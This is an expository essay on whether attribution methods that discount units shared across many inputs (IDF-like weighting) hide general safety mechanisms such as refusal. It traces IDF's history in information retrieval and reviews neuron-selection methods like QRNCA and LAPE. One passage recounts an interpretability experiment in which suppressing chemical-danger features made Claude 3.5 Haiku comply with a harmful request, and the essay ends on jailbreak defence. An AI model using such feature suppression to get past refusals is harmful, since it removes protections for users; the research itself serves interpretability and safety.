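# Does weighting attribution by specificity hide the shared mechanisms that matter for AI safety?

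## What attribution measures, and why some methods discount shared parts

Attribution means estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to a particular output. Some attribution methods lower the score of any part that scores highly on many different inputs, so that the parts specific to one input stand out, much as search engines give rare words more weight than common ones. This makes the results easier to read, but it may also lower the scores of general-purpose mechanisms that matter for safety, such as whatever makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

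Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia. It declines to write one for cleaning with both together, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which parts of the model caused the refusal. Some of these parts respond to the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. Others respond to many kinds of harmful request and lead to a refusal, and others respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant. Only the first group is specifically about cleaning chemicals, and whether the other two belong in an explanation of this refusal depends on what the analyst wants to know.

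### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so what an early layer adds can influence any later one. Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") blocks, which work on each position separately. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a single number, its activation.

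Neurons are not ideal units to score because many are active on several unrelated kinds of text instead of standing for one concept. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of learned features, only a few of which are active on any input. These features are called latents, and people can often name them. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, lists SAEs for recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which imitates what the MLP blocks compute.

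It is unclear whether the learned features are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to their subjects in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). About 200 ordinary neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, which is roughly as compact as the best results with SAE latents.

A unit is any part of a model that attribution can score, whether a head, a block, a neuron or a latent. A circuit is a small set of connected units that researchers hold causally responsible for a behaviour. The number of units an analyst can choose from depends heavily on their size. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

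### From an output to a list of units

The analyst first picks an output to explain. A whole refusal is unwieldy, so Lindsey and colleagues used the word "I" as a proxy and traced backwards from it, since Anthropic had trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize". For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents".

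The analyst then scores every unit. The most direct method is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on the original input and on a second input that should produce a different output, copies one unit's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. For "The parents", the second input is "The parent". For the refusal, it could be the request about bleach alone. Patching every unit takes a lot of compute because each unit needs its own run, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

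Gradients give a cheap estimate for all units at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a unit's activation changed slightly. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out why multiplying it by the activation is a reasonable score. If a neuron has activation $a$ and the model gives the answer probability $P(a)$, then

$$P(a) - P(0) \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}.$$

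The left side is the effect of switching the neuron off. The right side is a linear estimate of that effect, based on the slope at the neuron's current value. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between that value and zero. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slope over several points, while relevance patching (RelP) replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones.

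These refinements do not agree very well. Li and Subramani scored the same examples with RelP and with a form of integrated gradients, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They also measured the overlap between the resulting circuits of heads and blocks, as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both from integrated gradients, overlapped by 0.56. Which units score highest therefore depends partly on the scoring method, and anyone arguing over which units a discount removes has to allow for that.

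Comparing against a second input can also discount shared units, even before anyone applies an explicit weight. Gradient methods multiply the slope by the difference between a unit's activations on the two inputs, so a unit with the same activation on both scores zero, however much the output depends on it. In the refusal case, the features for a human-assistant conversation would probably drop out of a comparison with the bleach-only request, because that request is also a human-assistant conversation. They would reappear if the analyst compared against zero instead.

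After scoring, the analyst keeps the top units, perhaps the highest 10%, as the circuit and checks them by ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zero is simpler, but it can put the model into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. The circuit is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. Removing any large set of units does some damage, so Li and Subramani compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and composition.

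Lindsey and colleagues ran a harsher version on the bleach-and-ammonia refusal, pushing groups of features past zero to a negative multiple of their usual value. When they suppressed the chemical-danger features this way, Haiku complied with the request. Suppressing the harmful-request features stopped it from refusing outright, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than to an advertisement. Suppressing the human-assistant features made it open with a warning about the mixture instead of its usual apology. All three groups mattered, including the two that have no special connection with bleach. This is one prompt, and the method gave its inventors satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result is better read as a worked example than as a general account of refusal.

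Ablating units one at a time can also make them look unimportant when they compensate for each other. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged and grows as they change. With nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers already off, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, about where it had been, but removing all six raised it to 4.56.

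### Why the same units keep coming up

An analyst who repeats these steps over many queries will find some units near the top of many of the resulting lists. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset they traced, at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because neurons that are always active "do not seem to provide useful task-specific information".

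Shilov and colleagues turned the same judgement into a rule. They scored neurons on ten million prompts, kept the top five in each layer for each prompt, and called a neuron "always on" if it was in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. They dropped seventeen of these neurons from their groups. Three of the four that they name in the "an" example are also on the list that Arora and colleagues removed by hand. The two teams used different prompts and different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so these neurons look like a feature of the model family rather than an accident of one dataset.

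A specificity weight is a graded form of this filter. The analyst chooses a comparison set of queries, counts how many of their lists include a given unit, and multiplies the unit's score by a factor that shrinks as the count rises. A unit listed for one query in a hundred gets a large factor, while one listed for all hundred ends up with a score near zero. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, use a weight of this kind, with the same form as the inverse document frequency used in search engines. They discount neurons that recur across queries from different fields because, they write, these "are not critical neurons to the input query".

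Some methods discount shared units for a practical reason. If the first dozen entries are the same for a question about photosynthesis and a question about French history, they don't help anyone understand how the model answers either. But a unit left off the list is still part of the computation. When Shilov and colleagues tested whether the six "an" neurons were sufficient, they switched off all the other MLP neurons in those six layers except the four always-on ones. The predictions barely changed, with a median divergence of 0.053. This is good evidence about the six neurons, but because the other four were running throughout, it doesn't show that the model could do without them.

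Researchers looking for shared units instead average attribution scores over many inputs. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) examines models that judge how well a document answers a search query. To find neurons that matter for any input in that task, the study averages attribution scores over many samples from several datasets and keeps the neurons with the highest means. Lindsey and colleagues did much the same for refusal. They traced 200 varied harmful prompts, ranked features by average influence, and found several dozen that were consistently influential when the model refused. A specificity weight computed over those 200 prompts would tend to lower the ranking of the features with the highest average influence.

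### Important, distinctive, relevant to safety

In their remark about neurons that are "not critical", Chen and colleagues conflate two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a unit is important, meaning that the output on this query depends on it. Ablating the unit on the same query can answer that, with the reservations above. The second is whether the unit is distinctive of this query, which no experiment on a single query can establish because it depends on how the unit behaves on other queries.

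Li and Subramani point out that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, they found 17 units shared by the circuits for all six tasks they studied, which ranged from addition to multiple-choice science questions. Fourteen were entire MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker on every task. All six tasks paired inputs with corrupted second inputs, so pairing alone does not remove shared units, at least when the units are as large as a whole block.

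Whether a unit is relevant to safety depends on what it does and on what would go wrong if it failed or if someone tampered with it. Neither ablation scores nor counts across queries can determine this. The chemical-danger features in Haiku are distinctive, and a fault in them would endanger a narrow class of refusals. The harmful-request features are much less distinctive among harmful requests, but a fault in them could affect refusals on many subjects. An attention head that mostly attends to the start of the text may be necessary for every answer the model gives, safe or unsafe, so it is hard to call it a safety mechanism in any useful sense. A specificity weight depends only on the count, so it can't distinguish the harmful-request features from such a head if both appear on every list.

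It is unclear whether weighting attribution by specificity hides shared mechanisms that matter for safety. Refusal is the best-studied candidate for such a mechanism. Deception and goal tracking are others, if models have general mechanisms for them. No published study appears to have directly tested whether the weighting hides these mechanisms, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

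One view is that the discount is right, because shared units are mostly general infrastructure and removing them leaves the parts that explain the query. Another is that the discount hides what matters, because a mechanism that governs behaviour across many situations will appear on many lists and so lose its score. A third is that the effect depends on the comparison set. A refusal unit is common among harmful requests but rare among ordinary ones, so the same weighting could lower its rank in the first set and raise it in the second.

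## Specific words and important words: the debate in information retrieval

The weight that Chen and colleagues give to neurons comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents that answer a request. Researchers in that field have argued since 1972 over how much less a common word should count than a rare one. They could test their ideas on a few small collections where people had judged which documents were relevant to particular requests.

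### Counting documents instead of judging meaning

Indexers used to call a term specific when its meaning was narrow, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage". In *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (1972), Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed that search systems instead measure a term's specificity by the number of documents that contain it. A term found in fewer documents is more specific by this measure, whatever it means.

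The two ideas can conflict. The Keen collection, one of three she used in her tests, held 797 documents on information science. Its most common term was "index-", a stem that covers "index", "indexes" and "indexing". The term has a fairly exact meaning, but it appeared in 199 of the documents, so it did little to distinguish them.

Common terms caused trouble partly because searchers often used them. In the Cranfield collection of 200 documents on aerodynamics, the average term in the vocabulary occurred in nine documents, while the average term in a request occurred in 31.6. In the Keen collection, the figures were 6.1 and 44.8. A request made of such terms matches many documents, most of them irrelevant.

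One remedy is to delete the common terms from every request. *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons* (Spärck Jones, 2004) recalls that Elaine Svenonius, another retrieval researcher, advocated this in 1972. Spärck Jones had tried it on all three of her collections. In INSPEC, which had 541 documents, she deleted every term that occurred in 20 or more of them, which removed only 73 of the 1,341 terms.

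Retrieval researchers judge a search by its recall, the share of the relevant documents it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Removing the common terms did little to reduce precision, but it lowered the highest recall the searches could reach by at least 30%, and from 75% to 25% on the Keen collection.

Deleting the very common terms hurt retrieval because they made up about half of a typical request. One of them, "flow-", appeared in 12 of the 42 Cranfield requests. In the Keen collection, the relevant documents that a search found shared an average of only 1.8 terms with the request, so removing half its terms probably left many of these documents with nothing to match. In Spärck Jones's view, the deletion discarded useful terms along with unhelpful ones.

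She also tried the reverse, matching on common terms alone. Documents still matched nearly as many terms as before, and the rare terms had added only about one match per relevant document. But that one match helped rank relevant documents above the rest.

So she let every term count and made a match on a common term worth less. The mathematician Roger Needham suggested the formula. In a collection of $N$ documents, a term that occurs in $n$ of them has the weight

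$$f(N) - f(n) + 1,$$

where $f(n)$ is the whole number $m$ for which $2^{m-1} < n \le 2^m$. This is the logarithm of $n$ to base 2, rounded up. For the 200 Cranfield documents, $f(200)$ is 8. A term found in 90 documents has $f(90) = 7$ and therefore a weight of 2, while a term found in three has $f(3) = 2$ and a weight of 7.

A document's score is the sum of the weights of the request terms it contains. A document that matches two terms found in 15 and 43 documents scores 5 + 3 = 8, while one that matches two terms found in 3 and 7 documents scores 7 + 6 = 13. Simple matching would give each a score of 2.

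The weighting improved retrieval significantly on all three collections. The gain was as large as any that researchers had obtained on them by comparable means, including carefully constructed thesauri, and the weighting required only a count of how many documents contained each term.

Spärck Jones wrote that her weighting put more emphasis on a term's value for "distinguishing one document from another" than on its value as an indication of what the document is about. Even in a Cranfield document entirely about air flow, "flow-" would have the lowest weight of any term in the collection.

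### Why the "+1"?

Stephen Robertson worked at Aslib, the British association that published the journal. In a letter headed *Term specificity*, he asked why the formula ends in "+1" (Robertson, 1972). Apart from the rounding, $f(N) - f(n)$ is $\log_2(N/n)$, which would give a weight of zero to a term that occurs in every document. That seems right because such a term is useless for retrieval, but Spärck Jones's formula gives it a weight of 1.

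Robertson suspected that the rounding was the cause. Without the "+1", any Cranfield term in more than 128 documents would have a weight of zero, since $f$ is 8 for every number from 129 to 256. This affected only one term in the three collections, "flow-", which occurred in 144 of the 200 Cranfield documents.

In her published reply, Spärck Jones accepted the logarithm but defended her reluctance to discard a term unless it occurred in all or nearly all of the documents. "Flow-" was popular in requests and carried "some information, though admittedly not too much". The exact logarithm would have kept the term, with a weight of $\log_2(200/144)$, or about 0.47. The logarithm of $N/n$ became the standard form of the weight, known as inverse document frequency, or IDF.

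Robertson's letter also gave a reason for using a logarithm. The fraction $n/N$ is the probability that a random document contains the term. If terms occur independently, the probability that a document contains three terms is the product of their fractions. Adding the three IDFs gives the logarithm of one over that product. A document therefore scores highly when it contains a combination of request terms that would rarely occur together by chance.

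This is an argument about chance matches. It says nothing about which terms the relevant documents contain, and a searcher cares about those documents.

### The relevance weight

Four years later, Robertson and Spärck Jones (1976), in *Relevance weighting of search terms*, used a probabilistic theory of retrieval to derive a weight that took the relevant documents into account. Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, sets out the assumptions behind that weight and its connection with IDF.

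For each term in the request, let $p$ be the probability that a relevant document contains it, and $q$ the probability that a non-relevant document does. Suppose a system has to rank documents by how likely they are to be relevant. If a document contains the term, its odds of being relevant are multiplied by $p/q$. If it lacks the term, they are multiplied by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The term's weight is the difference between the logarithms of these two factors:

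$$w = \log\frac{p}{q} - \log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \log\frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q}.$$

Every document can then start from the same baseline, the score of a document with none of the request terms, and gain $w$ for each request term it contains. If the terms occur independently among the relevant documents, and also among the non-relevant ones, ranking documents by the sum of these weights gives the best possible order. Real words are not independent in this way, but the assumption is milder than the one in Robertson's letter, which required independence across the whole collection.

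The same weight can be split differently:

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The $p$ part depends only on the relevant documents and rises as more of them contain the term. The $q$ part depends only on the non-relevant documents and falls as more of them contain it. For a word like "the", $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal, so the two parts cancel and the weight is close to zero. A common term therefore gets a high relevance weight only when it is much more common in the relevant documents than in the rest.

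### IDF as a relevance weight with half the information missing

Before a search, nobody knows which documents are relevant, so $p$ is unknown. Estimating $q$ is much easier because nearly all the documents in a large collection are irrelevant to any given request. The term's frequency in the whole collection, $n/N$, is therefore a good substitute.

Croft and Harper (1979), in *Using Probabilistic Models of Document Retrieval Without Relevance Information*, dealt with the gap by giving $p$ the same value for every term. The $p$ part then becomes a constant $C$, and the weight is

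$$w = C + \log\frac{N-n}{n}.$$

If $p$ is one half, $C$ is zero. For a term that occurs in few documents, $N-n$ is almost the same as $N$, so what remains is almost exactly IDF. In tests on the full Cranfield collection of 1,400 documents, this way of starting a search did better than conventional ones and found at least one relevant document for more of the queries.

This gave IDF the theoretical basis it had lacked and also revealed a limitation. IDF is the right weight if relevant documents are equally likely to contain each request term, but it does not account for the difference when some terms occur in nearly all the relevant documents and others in few.

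When $p$ is fixed at one half, a term that occurs in more than half the documents gets a negative weight, because $N-n$ is smaller than $n$ and the logarithm is negative. For example, "flow-" occurs in 144 of the 200 Cranfield documents, so its weight would be $\ln(56/144)$, or about −0.94. A search for flow would therefore rank documents lower for mentioning it.

In 1997 Robertson and Stephen Walker traced this fault to the assumption that $p$ is fixed, which they thought unreasonable for frequent terms. Robertson describes their repair, which was to let $p$ rise with the term's frequency in the collection. Working back from their result, the $p$ part becomes

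$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = C + \log\frac{N}{N-n}.$$

Adding this to the $q$ part cancels the two $N-n$ terms and leaves $C + \log(N/n)$. With $C$ at zero, this is the formula from Robertson's 1972 letter, which never gives a negative weight. It implies that $p$ is about one half for a rare term, 0.78 for "flow-", and close to 1 for a term found in nearly every document. The weight of "flow-" is 0.33.

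The ordinary IDF formula thus already makes some allowance for common terms, but it makes the same allowance for every term of a given frequency, including those central to the request.

### When the common term deserves more weight

An invented example shows how far IDF and the relevance weight can diverge. In a collection of 10,000 documents, 20 are relevant to a request with two terms. The common term occurs in 18 of the relevant documents and in 30% of the others. The rare term occurs in two of the relevant documents and in 1% of the others. The weights below use natural logarithms, with IDF calculated as $\ln(1/q)$.

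| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ part | $q$ part | Relevance weight | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common term | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 3.04 | 1.20 |
| Rare term | 0.1 | 0.01 | −2.20 | 4.60 | 2.40 | 4.61 |

IDF gives the rare term nearly four times the weight of the common one. The relevance weight is higher for the common term, because the rare term is missing from most of the relevant documents.

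Finding the rare term in a document multiplies the odds of relevance by ten, whereas finding the common term multiplies them by only three. The common term still has the higher weight because its absence cuts the odds to a seventh of their previous value, while the absence of the rare term barely changes them.

Both effects matter when a system has to choose between two documents. If the terms are independent, a document that contains only the common term has about a 1 in 184 chance of being relevant, compared with about 1 in 350 for a document that contains only the rare term. The relevance weights correctly rank the first document higher, whereas IDF ranks the second higher.

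How often this happens in real searches depends on how $p$ varies, especially on whether it rises with $q$. In *Term Frequency and Term Value*, Robertson (1981) examined data on this question to compare two theories. Spärck Jones's weight was based on the assumption that the rarest terms are the most valuable. Gerard Salton, who led a rival research group at Cornell, held that terms of middling frequency are best. In a model by Salton and two colleagues, a term's value peaks when the number of documents containing it equals the number of relevant documents, and declines on either side.

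Salton's group had some experimental support for their curve, but Robertson doubted this evidence because of how they had estimated the weights. The usual formula adds 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and this alone creates a link between a term's weight and its frequency. A term that occurs in no document, or in every document, gives no evidence about relevance. But with ten relevant documents among 1,000, the formula gives the first a weight of about 2 in base-10 logarithms and the second about −2.

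Robertson used an estimate without this defect on 650 query terms from a collection at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He found little or no relationship between a term's frequency and its relevance weight. Weights dropped slightly among the most frequent terms, but most of the terms responsible were words that the indexing software should have excluded, and slightly lengthening the list of excluded words almost eliminated the drop. Very few terms were rare enough to test whether value also falls on the rare side of Salton's peak.

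This is awkward for IDF, which discounts common terms. The $q$ part of the weight necessarily falls as a term becomes more common. If the whole weight stays level, the $p$ part must on average rise to compensate, so the common terms in these queries also tended to occur in more of the relevant documents. These figures therefore gave no reason to discount those terms.

But Robertson noted that every retrieval test, including those on this collection, showed better results when common terms had less weight. He called this a puzzle and suggested that it might come from interactions between terms, which the theory assumes don't exist. His later work with Walker allowed $p$ to rise with frequency, which brings the theory closer to his data. By 2004 he thought that the relevance weight explained IDF's success fairly well. It explains why IDF is sensible when nobody knows anything about the relevant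 documents, but not the level scatter of 1981, since even the repaired formula predicts that weight declines with frequency.

IDF prevailed in practice. Search services for scientific literature were slow to adopt statistical methods, but AltaVista, an early web search engine, used IDF from the start. Spärck Jones estimated that her idea had taken about 25 years to come into practical use. Search engines usually combine IDF with a count of how often the term occurs within each document, and Robertson described such combinations as extraordinarily hard to beat. IDF may work well partly because it only has to weight the words in the search request, and people tend to choose words that they expect relevant documents to contain.

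### Predicting which terms the relevant documents contain

That help from the searcher becomes less reliable as queries get longer. *Information Retrieval with Verbose Queries* (Gupta and Bendersky, 2015), a survey, compares "Term limitations for US Congress members" with "Insurance Coverage which pays for Long Term Care". The word "term" is central to the first query and could almost be left out of the second. IDF gives it the same weight in both, because the number of documents containing "term" does not depend on the query.

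One response was to learn from examples which parts of a query matter. *Discovering Key Concepts in Verbose Queries* (Bendersky and Croft, 2008) examined long queries, such as a request for information on all kinds of material international support to either side in the Spanish Civil War. A person can see that the war is the key concept and that "material international support" only qualifies it. Their system combined features of the query with features of the collection and identified key concepts more accurately than IDF did.

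Zhao and Callan (2010), in *Term Necessity Prediction*, tried to predict the missing quantity $p$ directly. They called it term necessity because it is the share of relevant documents that contain the term, which is different from the necessity that ablation tests in a circuit. Earlier systems had either set $p$ to a constant or estimated it from IDF, and neither approach had been very effective.

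Zhao and Callan considered why a relevant document might lack one of the words in a query. The word may be marginal to the topic, the writer may have used a synonym, or the word may name a general kind of thing when the document names only particular instances. They turned each reason into something a program could measure. As Gupta and Bendersky explain, the program takes the top documents for the query and works out which words are used in similar ways. It then calculates how central each query word is to the topic, how many close substitutes it has, and how often those substitutes appear without it.

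IDF is also among the inputs, but rarity can, unexpectedly, be a sign that a term is *less* necessary, because many rare words are abstract ones that the relevant documents do not use. Traditional IDF weighting gives rarer terms more weight.

The program learned to predict necessity from requests with known relevant documents, and could then predict it for new requests. Zhao and Callan used the predictions to weight the terms in each query. This improved retrieval significantly in experiments with two popular retrieval models and six standard datasets.

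A term with low necessity may express exactly what the searcher means, but in words that most of the relevant documents don't use. Zhao and Callan (2012), in *Automatic Term Mismatch Diagnosis for Selective Query Expansion*, also used predicted necessity to find these terms, so that searchers could add alternatives for them and leave the rest of the query alone. Given good alternatives, this reduced the searcher's effort by a third. Giving such a term a low weight would have been a mistake, because the concept still mattered even though the wording was a poor match.

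In *Necessary and Frequent Terms in Queries*, Jiang and Allan (2014) show how much necessity varies in practice. Their 250 queries for a collection of news articles contained 663 terms, excluding words like "the". Only 18.5% of these terms occurred in every relevant document, 44.8% occurred in at least four-fifths of the relevant documents, and a third occurred in fewer than half. A fixed $p$ of one half describes most of these terms poorly.

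Jiang and Allan called a term necessary if at least 80% of the relevant documents contained it. They called it frequent if, among the documents that contained it, it appeared more heavily in the relevant ones. "Frequent" in this sense does not depend on how common the term is in the collection. Of the 663 terms, 224 were both necessary and frequent, 74 were only necessary, 149 were only frequent, and 216 were neither.

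They then measured how much a search engine could gain by treating these terms differently. They scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. A standard method that relies on how often each query term occurs in a document scored 0.438. When they gave extra credit for the mere presence of certain terms, choosing the best set for each query, the score rose to 0.503. When they also chose the best set of terms to count by frequency, the score reached 0.590, 35% higher than the standard method.

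That figure is an upper limit, because they chose the sets after seeing which ones gave the best results. A simple rule based on the measured properties of each term reached 0.476, which is 8.7% better than the standard method, but even this rule required knowing which documents were relevant. Both figures also combine the effects of the two properties, and some of the larger gain came from ignoring certain query terms.

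People are not much help in supplying the missing information. Jiang and Allan asked ten people to read queries and say which terms most of the relevant documents would contain. They said yes to 201 of the 252 terms, but only 88 of the 252 met the 80% threshold. Half of their answers were right, while always answering "no" would have been right 65% of the time. On the 100 queries they read, ranking documents by their judgments lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.416.

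## The case for discounting shared parts

The searcher helps IDF by choosing the words it has to weight. An attribution method must instead use one score to rank every neuron in the model, about 352,000 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, without any such help.

People who build these methods argue that the attribution score alone mixes up two kinds of neuron. According to *SCoNE* (2026), which edits neurons in models that answer from retrieved documents, attribution cannot distinguish neurons that "selectively respond to specific contexts" from neurons that "activate uniformly regardless of context content". The method therefore keeps neurons whose scores are high and vary between inputs. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) looks for neurons that promote a particular brand by taking each neuron's score for that brand and subtracting its average score for competing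 brands.

People discount shared neurons so that they can correct one fact or promote one brand without changing the rest of the model, because changing a neuron that contributes to every answer would change every answer.

### From a question to a dozen neurons

Of these methods, Chen, Dejl and Toni's Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA) is the most similar to IDF. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes QRNCA's weight as "akin to TF-IDF filtering", where TF-IDF is the usual combination of IDF with a word's count in a document.

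Gradient scoring needs a single output to explain, but a free-text answer has many tokens, so Chen and colleagues rewrite each question as multiple choice. They take the wrong options from answers to other questions in the same field and tell the model to reply with only a letter. One geography question asks for the name of the tendency of migration to decrease with distance. The right option, "distance decay", is C, so the output to explain is the probability of "C". The researchers use three differently worded prompts and shuffle the options so that a neuron does not score well just because the answer happened to be C.

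The attribution score is a form of integrated gradients. If a neuron normally has the value $\bar f$, and $P_j$ is the probability of the correct letter under prompt $j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{na}(n) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{\bar f}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{\partial P_j\!\left(\tfrac{k}{16}\bar f\right)}{\partial f}.$$

The inner sum adds up the slopes at 16 points between zero and the neuron's normal value. Dividing by $Z$, the total over all neurons, makes scores from different questions comparable.

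Neurons that score more than a fifth as high as the top neuron form the question's cluster. The specificity weight depends on how many of the clusters in the whole collection $C$ contain the neuron:

$$\mathrm{ica}(n) = \log\frac{|C|}{\mathrm{count}(n)+1}.$$

With 100 clusters and natural logarithms, a neuron found in only one cluster has a weight of 3.91. A neuron found in 30 has a weight of 1.17, one found in 99 has zero, and one found in all 100 is just below zero. Spärck Jones added 1 to her whole formula so that even a term in every document would keep some weight. Here the 1 is added to the denominator, which lowers the weights instead.

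The final score is the product, $\mathrm{na}(n) \times \mathrm{ica}(n)$, and the method keeps the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the cluster.

The weight was too weak. In the example above, a neuron in 30 clusters still has 30% of the weight of a neuron in one, so it ranks higher if its attribution score is more than 3.3 times as high. Chen and colleagues noticed that some high-scoring neurons still appeared across many clusters, so they added a second step that deletes "common neurons", which are those found in more than 30% of the clusters. After the deletion, a question about a school subject had 12.9 neurons left on average, and a question from their multilingual set had 15.2.

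### What the deleted neurons express

Chen and colleagues studied what the common neurons do by finding the tokens each one promotes most strongly. Two of their examples promote the option letters B and C. Others promote punctuation, short function words such as "in", "and" and "to", or connectives such as "respectively" and "while". One promotes the names of months.

The option letters are good evidence for the discount. Every question in the data asks for a letter, so a neuron that promotes "B" will score highly whenever B is the answer, whatever the question is about. Such neurons are on the lists because of the way the method poses its questions, and nobody who wants to know how a model recalls geography would miss them. (The months neuron is harder to explain this way.)

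But this way of reading neurons works best near the end of the model, where most of the common neurons are. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the neurons they had kept, many of which are in the middle layers, they got tokens that made little sense, such as "archivi" and "Einzeln". A shared neuron with a more abstract function would be hard to recognise this way. The filter also failed to remove some neurons for option letters.

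### Related and unrelated questions

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B with two sets of questions. The domain set has 552 high-school exam questions in six subjects. The language set has 600 questions about facts such as birthplaces and employers, divided among Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Russian.

For each question, they doubled the values of the selected neurons ("boost") or set them to zero ("suppress"), and recorded the percentage change in the probability of the correct letter. They then repeated this with the same neurons on randomly chosen questions from other fields. They measured quality by dividing the average change on related questions by the average change on unrelated ones, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means that changing the neurons affects unrelated questions as much as related ones, on average.

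| Neurons selected by | Domain, boost | Domain, suppress | Language, boost | Language, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score alone | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Score and inverse cluster weight | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Score, weight and common-neuron filter | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Without a discount, suppressing the neurons selected for a biology question damaged answers in other subjects nearly as much as answers in biology. With both discounts, the damage to biology was more than five times the damage to other subjects. The 30% cut-off accounts for more of the improvement than the IDF-like logarithmic weight in all four columns. The 41.2 may be an error, because the averages behind it, +248.64% and +6.91%, give a ratio of 36.0.

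### Picking neurons by language

A different kind of discount works from activations alone. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. If $p_k$ is that frequency for language $k$, dividing by the sum over all languages gives shares $p'_k$, and the neuron's score is the entropy of these shares:

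$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k.$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is zero for a neuron active in only one language and reaches its maximum, about 1.95 for seven languages, when a neuron is equally active in all of them. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also required each one to be active fairly often in at least one language (on more than 51.5% of tokens in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2). Without this requirement, a neuron that fires once in a million tokens, always in Vietnamese, would look perfectly specific.

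Switching these neurons off mostly damaged the intended language. GPT-4 graded the 70B model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. With the Chinese neurons off, the Chinese score fell from 4.30 to 2.46, while the Vietnamese score only fell from 3.70 to 3.64. When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from Everest, the model replied in a jumble of Traditional Chinese and English. Related languages were less well separated. Switching off the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, close to the 2.01 from switching off the Spanish neurons.

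LAPE did less well on computer code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to eleven programming languages and English. With 400 neurons per language, disabling the selected neurons mostly harmed the language they were selected for. With larger sets, disabling the neurons selected for C# and Java in Llama 3.1 8B harmed other languages almost as much as the target. In CodeLlama 7B, with more than 12,500 neurons, other languages were sometimes harmed more than the target. C# and Java resemble other programming languages, and Kargaran and colleagues found that the model represents them similarly. A neuron that is active mainly on Java can still take part in a computation used for C++.

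Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, question whether the neurons LAPE selects matter even to their own language. In Llama 2 7B, masking LAPE's Vietnamese neurons slightly raised accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test, from 37.2% to 38.3%, while masking the same number of random neurons lowered it to 36.0%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, who found a clear rise in the 7B model's prediction errors on the target language. The measures differ, though, and predicting the next word of Vietnamese may depend on neurons that a reading test does not need.

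Le and Li's own method selects neurons whose contribution to the output is concentrated on a few inputs in one language. Masking the Vietnamese neurons it selected lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, but it also lowered the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%, so English also depended substantially on those neurons.

### Why a safety engineer might discount

The most direct safety argument for discounting shared parts comes from work on defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to strengthen refusal by changing as few neurons as possible. They point out that earlier methods often select neurons that matter for everything, and that changing one by mistake "costs utility for no defensive gain".

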